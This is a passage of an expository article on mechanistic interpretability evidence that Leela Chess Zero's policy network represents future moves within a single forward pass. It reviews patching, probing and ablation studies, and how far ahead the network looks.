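# Learned look-ahead in chess and Sokoban networks, and what it implies about the unit of agency

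## What is a pass, and what would count as planning inside one?

A trained neural network uses learned look-ahead when it represents future moves internally and uses those representations to choose its current move. Researchers have studied this mostly in networks that play games, because a game defines which moves are possible and gives a clear standard for which are good. The best evidence comes from the network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, and from smaller networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. Look-ahead matters beyond games because having plans is one of the usual marks of an agent. If something in such a system plans, we can reasonably ask whether the agent is the network, a single run of it, or a larger system that includes it.

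*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a running example in which White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where a black pawn can take it. Taking the knight is Black's only reply, and a white rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. A human who plays the knight move has normally foreseen the rook move. Leela's network also plays the knight move, although on a simple count of pieces the move loses a knight. It does so in one run from input to output, without writing out a tree of moves. Can it have taken the rook move into account?

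### One run from board to move

A forward pass, or pass for short, is one run of a neural network from its input through all its layers to its output. The input, here a chess position, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and sends the results to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Training fixes the weights, so only the activations change from one position to the next.

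Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture that also underlies language models. A language model keeps a separate list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), while Leela's network keeps one for each of the board's 64 squares and revises these lists in 15 successive layers. Each layer has two parts, described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The feed-forward part transforms each square's list separately. The attention part carries information between squares. For each square, an attention head computes a weight for every square on the board, then adds a mixture of information from their lists, in proportion to the weights.

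*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an attention head in a closely related chess network. A white rook stands on c1, and the head directs that square's attention to c5, where Black has a pinned knight. One component of the weights is higher for squares with important pieces and another is higher for squares a rook's move away; together they single out the knight. Leela's network has 24 such heads in every layer, 360 in all, each with 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights.

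After the last layer, the network scores each pair of source and target squares, discards the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. A network that maps a situation to a probability for each possible action is a policy network. Leela's network has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

A pass goes through the same 15 layers whether the position is easy or hard, so any look-ahead has to happen within them. Nothing carries over to the next pass. The original network receives the last few positions of the game along with the current one, but Jenner and colleagues retrained it to do without them, so each pass in their version starts from the present board alone. If that network has a plan, it must rebuild it at every move. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a set of activations that persists from one step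 to the next and changes with each new input. The DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), the Sokoban network with the most evidence behind it, is recurrent. A language model produces one token per pass, and that token becomes part of the input to later passes.

### Looking ahead from outside: Monte Carlo tree search

Chess programs have traditionally looked ahead by explicit search. Deep Blue, which beat the reigning world champion in a 1997 match, combined search with hand-crafted rules for evaluating positions. AlphaZero, published in 2018, replaced those rules with a trained network, whose outputs guided a Monte Carlo tree search. Leela follows AlphaZero, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes Leela's procedure.

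For each legal move in a position, the program stores three numbers: the prior *P*, which is the probability from the policy network; the number of visits *N*; and the mean value *Q* of all the positions it has evaluated below that move. Every round starts from the present position and follows, at each branching, the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N}$$

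where *N*<sub>all</sub> is the number of visits to all the moves from that position taken together, and *c* is a factor that grows slowly with the number of visits. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has neglected, and it shrinks as visits to a move accumulate. When a round arrives at a position it has not met before, the network runs once on that position. The estimated probability of winning minus that of losing then travels back up the path and enters the averages, with its sign reversed at every move, since a gain for one player is a loss for the other. After many rounds the engine plays the move with the most visits.

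In the knight example, the search would find the checkmate by reaching it three moves down the tree. There the rules of chess settle the outcome, so the program needs no estimate and passes the result back up to the knight move. Every step can be inspected because the program stores the positions, visits and values. Research on learned look-ahead removes the search and keeps only the policy network, which runs one pass per position. The network is still strong on its own, and Jenner and colleagues report that it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

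The policy network's training gives a reason to suspect that it does something search-like. It is trained to match the distribution of visits from tree searches, so in one pass it has to approximate a result that took the search many passes. But training could have produced a compact procedure that examines future moves, or a large stock of rules of thumb that usually lead to the same answer.

### Reading activations and changing them

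To find out which of these happened, researchers need to know what the activations represent. Their basic tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. An experimenter runs the network on many positions, records the activations at some layer, and labels each position with the fact of interest, such as the square where the player's move after next will land. The experimenter then trains the probe to predict the label from the activations, without changing the network.

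A high probe score means little without a comparison. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that even a network with random weights preserves a good deal of information about its input, and that a powerful probe can memorise answers that the activations do not contain. Experimenters therefore train the same kind of probe on a randomised copy of the network, or on random labels, and compare the scores.

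Those controls help establish that the information is present, but they do not show whether the network uses it. Belinkov regards this gap as a main limitation of probing. The probe is trained separately from the network, and its training does not depend on what later layers do with the activations. Belinkov cites experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained networks on data in which a certain property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property.

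The facts that make h4 the mating square, such as where the rook stands and how little room the black king has, are already on the board before White moves. A network that only encoded those facts would contain enough information for a probe to identify the rook move, even if the network never represented it as a future move.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) measured this gap. They trained one probe to predict the direction in which the player would next leave each square, and another to do the same for boxes. On the F1 scale, where 100 is perfect, the player probe scored 72.3 and the box probe 86.4. They then edited the activations so that each probe gave a different answer, and counted how often the network's action changed to match. This happened in 49.3% of cases on average for the box probe and 7.1% for the player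 probe. The player probe therefore predicted moves fairly well from activations that had little effect on the network's actions when edited along the probe's direction. In a follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of the shortfall to the probes, which had also given weight to activations that only correlate with the plan.

Claims that a network uses particular information therefore need interventions. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on a "clean" position and on a "corrupted" one that differs slightly, such as by an added or missing piece. The experimenter then reruns the clean position, but replaces the activation at one place, such as one square in one layer, with the activation from the corrupted run. If the output changes markedly, that place held information that the network needed for its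 answer and that differed between the two positions. If the two boards differ in too many respects, almost every activation differs too, and the result doesn't isolate any particular information.

Ablation is cruder. The experimenter sets an internal quantity to zero and observes what the network loses. Since any damage may impair a network, an ablation needs a control, such as zeroing an equal number of other quantities. Steering adds something to the activations to bring about a predicted change in behaviour. Its strength needs tuning, because in the Sokoban experiments steering too weakly did nothing and steering too strongly made the network act at random. Barez and colleagues add that successful steering may shift several features at once or work through a route that the network does not normally take, so it is evidence of causal influence but not an explanation of the mechanism. A failed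 intervention is also hard to interpret, because networks often hold the same information in several places and the remaining copies can make up for the loss.

Studies of Leela report the effects of interventions as changes in log odds. For a move with probability *p*, the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1−*p*). A drop of 1.88, the average that Jenner and colleagues measured for one kind of patch, divides the odds by *e*^1.88, or about 6.5. That would take a move from 50% to about 13%, or from 90% to about 58%. If a move is already unlikely, a large drop in log odds can be a change of only a few percentage points. For example, Sandmann and colleagues report an ablation that took a move from 5.8% to 1.0%, a fall of 1.79 in log odds.

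Log odds suit a policy network because of how it computes probabilities. The network raises *e* to the power of each move's score and divides by the sum of these values over all legal moves. A move's log odds are therefore its own score minus a quantity that depends only on the other moves' scores. An intervention that lowers one move's score by 1.88 and leaves the others unchanged lowers that move's log odds by exactly 1.88, however likely the move was at first.

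### Plan, look-ahead, planning, search

Using these tools to test for planning inside a pass requires a definition of planning. In older work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), an agent plans if it consults an explicit world model, a component built to predict what its actions will lead to, and picks the action with the best predicted result. By this strict standard, a network with no such component cannot count as planning, whatever happens inside it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, drop the requirement of a separate component and allow the agent to make its predictions in any way. On their account, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

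Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues use different definitions. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network *causally represents* a plan if a simple model such as logistic regression can extract those actions from its internal state with sufficient accuracy, and if changing the state changes the actions as that model predicts. Search also requires the network to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. Jenner and colleagues make a similar distinction in chess. They claim that the network looks ahead along a single line of play, with representations of future moves affecting its choice of the present one. They reserve "search" for comparing several lines, which they did not test for.

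These definitions can classify the same network differently. A network might memorise an opening, represent its next few moves and play them in order. If editing the representation changes the moves, the network has a causally represented plan. But it has not evaluated anything, so it does not plan in the sense of Bush and colleagues, nor does it search. Another network might sketch a single route for a box, detect that a wall blocks it and repair the route. Bush and colleagues accept the avoidance or improvement of bad plans as evidence of evaluation, so this network could satisfy all their conditions without ever comparing complete plans. Monte Carlo tree search meets every definition, which makes it a convenient standard of comparison. It is a misleading template, though, because a network could do much less than tree search and still represent future moves in a way that influences its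 present one.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that Leela's network represents more than one sequence of moves. To count as search under the stricter definition, the network would also have to evaluate those sequences and choose between them on that basis. From here on, *look-ahead* means that representations of future moves help determine the present one, and *search* means generating, evaluating and comparing several candidate plans. *Planning*, as Bush and colleagues use the term, lies between the two, since it adds evaluation to look-ahead but doesn't require comparing rival plans.

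### The rival explanation: many rules about the present board

A strong move is poor evidence of planning inside a pass. Jenner and colleagues note at the outset that a network might instead choose well using a vast collection of heuristics about the current position. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, is often good, and a network can recognise the geometry without representing the capture that follows. Thousands of such patterns, each adding a little to the score of some move, might produce strong play.

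The idea has some independent support. Jenner and colleagues cite evidence that transformer-like networks tend to add up the results of many shallow computations. Sandmann and colleagues cite a study by Nikankin and others, who found that language models can solve sums with an ensemble of heuristics and no general algorithm for addition. Bush and colleagues take the same rival explanation seriously in Sokoban. DRC networks do better when they get extra time to compute before acting, which looks like planning but could have another cause.

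The look-ahead and heuristics accounts differ in how the network gets from input to output. On both accounts, the output depends only on the current position, as it does in a tree search of fixed depth. If the network looks ahead, an intermediate result represents a particular later move, and the choice of the present move depends on that result. On the heuristics account, the network scores current moves using features of the current board, and any trace of later moves is a by-product.

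That difference can be tested. In the knight position, if the network looks ahead, disturbing what it represents about the rook's arrival on h4 should lower the probability of the *knight* move far more than a similar disturbance on an arbitrary square. But heuristics might also explain this result, since h4 already matters as an open square near an exposed king. Two refinements make that explanation less plausible. The first is to choose corruptions that greatly affect the strong network but barely affect a weaker one, on the assumption that the two networks share shallow rules. The second is to interfere only with the network's information about what the rook would do once on h4, leaving its information about the present board as intact as possible. The most direct evidence would be that replacing one represented future with another changes the present action to suit it. If the represented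 future were only a by-product, a probe could read it just as easily, but replacing it would not change the move.

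## How do we know that Leela's network represents future moves?

Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network looks ahead in the knight position and about 22,500 others. They disturbed its activations where a future move should be represented if it does, and compared the damage with that from similar disturbances elsewhere. They also trained a probe to read the future move directly from the activations.

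In the knight position, the black king stands on h8, next to a pawn on h7. The white knight moves to g6 with check (1st move), and the pawn has to take it (2nd move). The capture takes the pawn off the h-file, so the white rook can move from d4 to h4 and give mate (3rd move). A move's target square is the square where the piece lands, so the targets here are g6, g6 again and h4.

### A network trained on another model's searches

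The Leela project had released this network for general use. It has 15 layers and, by the team's count, 109 million parameters, about as many as the small version of the language model GPT-2. (Sandmann and colleagues put the figure at about 95 million.) The network keeps a list of 768 numbers for each square. Its input specifies which piece stands on each square and which other squares some type of piece could reach from there in one move, so the network has the basic geometry of chess from the start.

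A move's score depends only on the final lists for the two squares it connects, so any information that affects the knight move's score must reach g6 or the knight's starting square by the last layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares they connect, which for the rook's move are d4 and h4. If that information helps to select the knight move, some part of the network must carry it to one of the knight move's two squares before the pass ends. So they looked for unusually important activations on the rook's squares in the middle layers, and for a route from there to g6.

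The network's developers trained this version by supervised learning on the results of tree searches that an earlier model had run. Monroe and colleagues trained a newer Leela network the same way, using games in which the search examined 600 nodes for each move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which reports fine-tuning a network of this newer kind, also describes it as imitating recorded search statistics, and contrasts this with training on a conventional engine's evaluations of moves.

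In the knight position, the visit counts from such a search would favour the knight move but would not record the line of play that made it the preferred move. A forward pass is therefore partly a compressed version of search done elsewhere, and that compressed version may not include the future moves.

### Choosing the puzzles and the damage

Strong human players can judge many positions without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where calculation should matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. After filtering, they kept about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

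The filter used a much weaker network, a convolutional one with 390,000 parameters. The team discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation, since shallow rules might be enough to solve it. They also discarded it if Leela's network gave any of those moves less than 50%, because a network that fails a puzzle may be representing a wrong line, and an experimenter can't tell which one to look for. They kept only puzzles where the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. If Black had two good answers to the knight, White's next move might depend on Black's choice, and there would be no single 3rd move to find.

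The weak network also helped choose the corrupted boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred small changes by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept a change only if Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the weak network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2, as from 50% to 45%. This excluded crude changes, such as adding an enemy pawn that attacks the target square, because the weak network would react to those too. The program also rejected changes that made the position much better for the player, for instance by leaving the enemy queen open to capture. From the remaining boards, it chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

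In the knight position, the selected change is on h6, between h4 and the black king, where a piece would block the rook's check.

### The square where the rook will land

The team then patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. In the knight position, the most important square changes across layers. In an early layer it is h6, the only square on which the two inputs differ. In a late layer it is g6, which feeds directly into the knight move's score. We would expect both results from the architecture alone. But in the middle layers the most important square is h4, which is the same in both inputs and has no direct part in scoring the knight move.

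The pattern holds across the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues also identified the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the 1st move's target and the square they had changed. Patching these squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to about 37%.

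This comparison favors the other squares, because the experimenters fixed the 3rd move's target in advance but chose its competitor after seeing which of 61 squares had the largest effect. Erik Jenner argued in an interview with Filan, on episode *38.3* of the podcast AXRP, that the target squares are therefore unlikely to matter only for heuristic reasons.

The results supported only half of the original guess, though. The squares that pieces leave, such as d4, were not similarly important, and the team does not know why. Patching also replaces the entire list for h4, including any information about the present board. The result therefore shows that the knight move depends on information stored at h4, but not that this information is about the rook's future move there.

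### From h4 to g6 through a single weight

To find out how the information travels, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. In the knight position, that means from h4 to g6.

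The team describes this as moving information "backward in time", meaning from a later move in the game to an earlier one. Inside the network, the transfer takes place within one layer of a single forward pass.

They then set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, and losing one would normally make little difference. The head's location also fits the patching results, in which the 3rd move's target is important around layers 10 and 11 and the 1st move's target matters most after layer 12.

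The large effects come from a minority of puzzles. In the others, the information may take a different route, or the choice of move may depend less on it. Jenner and colleagues expect other heads to also carry information from later moves to earlier ones.

The same head, L12H12, also affects the network's estimate of who will win. Ablating it reduced the log odds of a win by 0.49, and the team's other interventions gave similar results when measured this way instead of by the log odds of the best move. The two outputs share the 15 layers and differ only in the small components at the end, so the effect does not come from a peculiarity in how the network scores moves.

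### What a rook on h4 would do

A network that looks ahead to the rook's move must also compute what the rook would accomplish on h4. Jenner and colleagues inspected the network's attention patterns and found heads that seem suited to this. They include 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. These piece-movement heads make up more than a fifth of the network's 360 heads and are spread fairly evenly over the layers.

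The experimenters blocked the information flowing out of the 3rd move's target square, but only in the heads that match the piece making that move. In the knight position, this would block what the rook heads carry away from h4, including anything they pass along the h-file towards the king. The experimenters left the connection between h4 and d4 intact, so that the network could still represent the rook's move and would lose only its consequences. They wanted consequences that still needed working out, so they used only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the 3rd move, which excludes the knight position.

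In 60% of these puzzles, the cut reduced the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5. The same cut in the heads for other piece types had little effect, and so did cutting the flow out of a random square.

This result is harder to explain with simple rules about the present board than the patching result. The experimenters did not directly change the network's record of h4, and the other heads could still read it. We would not expect a rule that rewards open squares near the enemy king to depend on rook heads when a rook is about to arrive and on knight heads when a knight is. But Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that piece-movement heads probably have many simpler functions as well. A rule about which lines the rook could use from its present square might also depend on the rook heads, and the control with other piece types would not detect it. The experimenters left the connection to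 d4 intact, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

### Reading the rook's move with a probe

The interventions show that something on h4 matters. To test whether the activations identify the 3rd move, the team trained a probe modelled on L12H12. It takes the target of the 1st move as given and assigns every square *y* a probability of being the target of the 3rd:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left((h^L_y)^\top U^\top V\, h^L_{t_1} + c\right)$$

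Here *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>3</sub> are the two target squares, and *h*<sup>L</sup><sub>y</sub> is the list of 768 numbers for square *y* after layer *L*. The matrices *U* and *V* and the bias *c* are learned. Each matrix condenses one such list to 32 numbers, and the product of the two condensed lists is the pair's score. The softmax function turns the 64 scores into probabilities, as the network does with its move scores. In the knight position, the probe starts from g6, scores every square against it and should give h4 the highest probability. A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, starts from h4 and predicts the square the piece comes from, d4.

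The probe is called bilinear because its score is linear in each of the two lists. Attention heads compare squares in much the same way, so a successful probe shows that the information is in a form a head could use, but not that any head uses it.

Jenner and colleagues trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy in predicting the target square of the 3rd move mostly rose from layer to layer and reached 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. This is still well above the 1 in 64 expected from random guessing, perhaps because the input already contains the geometry of piece movement. But it is far below 92%, so most of the information the probe uses comes from training.

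The probe's 92% score depends partly on the filter, which had removed most puzzles where the 3rd move was hard to predict even in principle. Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would have left him quite worried about any claim about the mechanism. He thinks the probe and the interventions make up for each other's weaknesses, because the probe is plainly about future moves but shows only a correlation, while the interventions show causation but require an argument to connect them with future moves.

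The team has not shown that using the probe to replace the rook's move with another future move changes the first move to match. Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harmed the network's play, but that random changes did similar harm.

### How much depends on the choice of puzzles?

All these figures come from puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected because they seemed likely to require look-ahead. In the comments on the team's post about the paper, Jenner wrote that, from informal observation, the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions. He added that much of Leela's strength comes from making very good decisions in normal positions, which accumulate over a game.

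The team also adopted the filter partly because of early results. According to the post, experiments on ordinary tactical puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, and the results became much cleaner once the team discarded puzzles that the weaker network could solve. According to the paper, the team chose the exact thresholds by looking at puzzles and did not tune them on interpretability results. Even so, an average such as 1.88 log odds measures the effect on the puzzles where it is easiest to find.

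Selecting puzzles this way affects how common look-ahead appears to be, but it is a less convincing explanation of why the effects exist. The filter used only the two networks' move probabilities, not their activations, so nothing in it favoured puzzles in which h4, or its equivalent, would be important. Sandmann and colleagues make the same point about their own dataset, and they found similar patterns in puzzles that the network gets wrong.

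Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network uses look-ahead in some positions. Jenner told Filan that even some of the selected puzzles showed practically no effect. The team examined a number of these by hand and could explain many of them, though he conceded that the explanations might not convince readers. He guesses that look-ahead always runs to some extent and that heuristics have already settled the move in many positions, but the experiments do not test this.

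The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the 1st and 2nd moves have the same target square, from 47% to 83%. These are mostly sacrifices like the knight move, which the weak network tends to miss. Jenner and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments separately on puzzles with the same target and puzzles with different targets. The effects were generally much stronger when the targets were the same, but most followed the same pattern in both groups.

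L12H12 was the exception. When the first two moves had different target squares, zeroing the head's single weight from the 3rd target to the 1st did less damage than zeroing all its other weights, so the head may have another function in those positions. Cruz later sorted puzzles by which target squares coincide and reached a similar conclusion. L12H12 mattered most when the first two moves shared a target and the 3rd went elsewhere. When all three targets differed, patching any single head had little effect. The clearest mechanism by which a future move influences the present one is thus largely specific to sacrifices.

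The route is also ambiguous when two moves share a target square. In the knight position, information arriving at g6 could concern the knight's move or the pawn's capture. To separate the two, the team took puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves have different targets and cut the connection in L12H12 from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd move's target. This had even less effect than cutting the connection to the 1st move's target, so the player's own move appears to be the one that matters.

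### The missing reply

The rook's mate works only because the pawn has left the h-file, so a full representation of the line would include Black's capture on the 2nd move. But in positions where the 2nd move has a separate target square, patching that square had no effect comparable to patching the 3rd move's target square. Jenner and colleagues say they are unsure why.

They offer two possible reasons. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, which is plausible given that the weak network had to predict it. Or the measurement may be unable to detect the reply, because removing an opponent's best answer does not make one's own move any worse. In the knight position, for example, Black's only reply to the check is to take the knight. If the network lost the information that the pawn can take, the knight move would look like immediate mate, so its log odds should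 rise if they changed at all.

Cruz also found no significant direct effect from the opponent's moves when they were to different squares from the player's, although probes could recover information about them. There is causal evidence that the network represents and uses the player's next move, but the evidence that it represents a complete sequence, including the opponent's reply, comes mainly from probes.

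### Look-ahead or a pattern several moves long?

A commenter on Jenner and colleagues' post accepted the measurements but disputed their interpretation. On this view, the network has learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it also learns that the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can block the check from h6, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network with such a pattern needs information about h4, so disturbing that square would harm its play even if it never looked ahead.

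The commenter distinguishes look-ahead from pattern matching by how the network obtains the information. Look-ahead is a general procedure that predicts a move and assesses the resulting position, so it should handle combinations that never occurred in training. Suppose no training game had shown a bishop blocking this kind of mate. A network that looked ahead would still find the block when it examined the position after the rook's move, while a network that relied on patterns would keep recommending the knight sacrifice.

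Jenner answered that the two descriptions are ends of a continuum. A network could learn the rule for these exact squares, then for their mirror image, then for other pieces landing on g6, and so on towards a general algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle. His main evidence that it has gone some way beyond separate patterns was that the attention heads seem to serve the same purpose in a broad range of positions.

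The experiments partly support him. The team defined squares by their role in the principal variation, not their location on the board, and found that the same head or group of heads matters for the same role in many different puzzles. We would have little reason to expect this if the network had stored thousands of unrelated patterns. But the team did not control what was in the network's training data, so the results cannot show how it would handle a truly new combination. The commenter's objection therefore limits how general we can claim the look-ahead is. It has less force against the narrower claim that a representation of the rook's move helps to select the knight's, since a learned pattern could contain such a representation.

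The experiments also don't show how the network finds its moves. Jenner told Filan that it might start from an attractive mate and find a move that prepares it, or it might evaluate each possible first move by its best continuation. The paper's evidence fits both. The paper also follows only one line in each puzzle, and its main experiments stop at the 3rd move. Cruz later tried to go beyond these limits. In the post, Jenner strongly suspects that the network sometimes compares several lines, but he also describes a simpler possibility, in which the network examines one promising line and, if that fails, falls back on a move that merely looks safe.

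## How far ahead does Leela look, and does it compare lines of play?

In the knight position, White has a single winning move, and the line ends when the rook reaches h4. In harder positions, a search program must follow a longer line or compare where two promising first moves lead. Cruz tested Leela's network on puzzles of both kinds, using the same probes, patches and ablations as Jenner and colleagues.

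### Sorting puzzles by where the moves land

The attention head L12H12 carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's, and it had turned out to matter mainly in sacrifices. Cruz therefore sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. Each move gets a digit for its target square, numbered from 1 in order of first appearance, and moves to the same square share a digit. The knight position, with moves to g6, g6 and h4, belongs to set 112. In set 11223, the opponent captures the piece that made the 1st move and then the piece that made the 3rd, and the player moves to a new square on the 5th move.

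Cruz then patched every head in turn, set by set:

| Set | Where the three moves land | Heads with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures on the 1st move's square; the 3rd move goes elsewhere | L12H12, which lowers the log odds of the best move by 0.73 |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The player's 3rd move captures where the opponent has just landed | None stands out |
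| 123 | All three squares differ | None stands out |

A fall of 0.73 would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 33%. Sets 122 and 123 show no comparable effect, so the best-understood route by which a future move influences the present one is missing there. The network still solves these puzzles. Patching the 3rd move's target square has a moderate effect in set 123 and a weak one in set 122. Information about that move may travel by many routes at once, or the network may depend on it less.

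L12H12 also matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate than in those won some other way. L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in puzzles won without checkmate, and contributes only in longer puzzles. We would not expect a general search procedure to need separate components for mates and other gains, so the division suggests that training produced several specialised mechanisms.

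### From the 3rd move to the 7th

The 5th and 7th moves are the player's third and fourth, counting the one the network is about to choose. To study the 7th, Cruz collected about 2,200 long puzzles. Because such puzzles are scarce, Cruz used a looser filter, which let the weak network give the best first move a probability of up to 20% and set no condition on its prediction of the reply.

The further ahead a move was, the less accurately a probe could read it. In set 1123456, the probe's accuracy for the 7th move's target was only slightly better than on a network with random weights. In patching experiments, disturbing the 5th move's target usually lowered the log odds of the best first move, though the size of the effect varied greatly between sets. Disturbing the 7th move's target had a small effect. Cruz concludes that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead and that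 the 7th move is close to its limit. The evidence is much firmer for the 5th move than for the 7th.

The variation between sets follows a rule based on the target squares of a player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. The target of that next move matters most if the reply was a capture on the square the player had just moved to (pattern AAC). It matters less if all three squares differ (ABC), and least if the player captures where the opponent has just landed (ACC). The ordering is the same for moves 3, 4 and 5 as for moves 1, 2 and 3, and roughly holds for moves 5, 6 and 7. The 5th move's target therefore has a strong effect in set 11223, a moderate one in 11234 and hardly any in 11233. Head L12H12 largely follows the same rule. In set 11223, where AAC occurs twice, it carries information mainly from the 5th move's target, not the 3rd's.

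This is some of the best evidence that the network reuses a mechanism at different points in a line. A network that stored unrelated rules would have to learn "sacrifice, then strike elsewhere" separately for each stage. But the mechanism responds to an arrangement of squares, and Cruz describes it as general pattern-matching. In sets 12334 and 12344, L12H12 also departs from what the rule predicts.

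The mechanism also does not resemble a tree search, in which the 5th move's value would reach the 1st move through the 3rd. In sets 11223 and 12223, L12H12 connects the 5th move's target to the 3rd's. But a head runs only once per forward pass, so L12H12 cannot also carry the updated result to the 1st move's target. A head in a later layer could, but Cruz does not trace such a chain. In sets 11223 and 11234, L12H12 links the 5th move's target directly to the 1st's.

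### When two first moves look equally good

A reader of the post by Jenner and colleagues argued that if the network can follow one line in a pass, it should be able to follow several at once, because neural networks usually have spare computation. The reader asked whether anyone could find evidence of this.

Cruz looked for evidence that Leela compares lines of play in puzzles with two plausible first moves. Leela's network had to give each first move a probability of at least 30%. In each line, it then had to give one reply and one follow-up a probability of at least 70% each. One of the two lines had to be the puzzle's principal variation, which could not end in mate. The two first moves and two third moves had to land on four different squares, so that a patch on one square would disturb only one of these moves. Of more than 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met all the conditions.

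Patching the target square of B's 1st move consistently raised the odds of A, which is expected because the architecture makes B's score depend directly on that square. The results for the 3rd moves are more informative. Patching the target square of B's 3rd move often raised the odds of A's 1st move, and disturbing A's 3rd move often favoured B. The network therefore represents something about both continuations in the same pass, and both influence its choice of first move.

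Does it also compare them? When A and B share nearly all the probability, the log odds of A depend on little besides the two moves' scores, *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub>:

$$\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} \approx s_A - s_B$$

Anything that lowers B's score by 1 will raise A's log odds by about 1, even if no layer has compared the two lines. Cruz's result is what we would expect if the network scored each first move separately, using that move's continuation, and the scores affected each other only when they were converted to probabilities. The ablations support this reading. L12H12 carried information from the 3rd move to the 1st within each line, but no significant information between the lines.

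The sample also limits the result. Cruz plots effects for four sets of 36 to 111 puzzles each, and in at least half of the puzzles the two first moves had noticeably unequal probabilities.

Cruz also looked for positions from set 112 in which two different first moves both force mate in two. The Lichess database seemed to contain none, so he composed some by hand. In these positions, L12H12 did connect squares across the two lines, but the network sometimes chose neither mate, even when the position was fairly simple. A second winning line should not make a search program fail, since finding either one is enough. A network that relies on familiar patterns could well fail on an arrangement that was rare or absent in its training games.

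### Tracing the features behind each candidate

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to identify what information the important squares hold. They studied BT4, a newer Leela network that also has 15 layers but uses 1,024 numbers per square and 32 attention heads per layer.

Single numbers in a network's activations are hard to interpret because each usually takes part in representing many different things. Lin and colleagues therefore trained sparse replacement layers, which imitate the original layers using a large vocabulary of features, only a few of them active at a time. For the feed-forward part of a layer, the replacement computes

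$$z = \operatorname{TopK}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D z + b_D$$

where *x* is a square's list on entering the layer and *ŷ* approximates what the original would have produced from it. The vector *z* has 16,384 entries, one for each feature, and TopK sets all but the 30 largest to zero. A second kind of replacement imitates attention, with features that each bring a single number to a square and show which other squares it came from. The researchers label a feature by looking at the positions and squares where it is most active. One feature responds to the player's own pawns, for example, and another to squares that an enemy rook defends along a rank.

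To trace a candidate move, Lin and colleagues subtract each active feature's contribution in turn and measure how the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features and link two of them if removing the earlier one substantially changes the later one. In a position with the same sacrifice as in the running example, the trace for the knight move includes features for the h7 pawn's control of g6 and a group of features for a rook attack on h4. Other features, including one in layer 14, carry the information about the rook back to g6. This agrees with what Jenner and colleagues found by other means in an older network, and it adds labels to the information on h4. But the labels are approximate, and the replacement layers leave out part of the original computation, missing more than a third of the variation in the output in some layers.

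Lin and colleagues also asked whether different candidate moves depend on the same features. For each of the network's top two moves they took the 100 most influential features, *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub>, and computed

$$O = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

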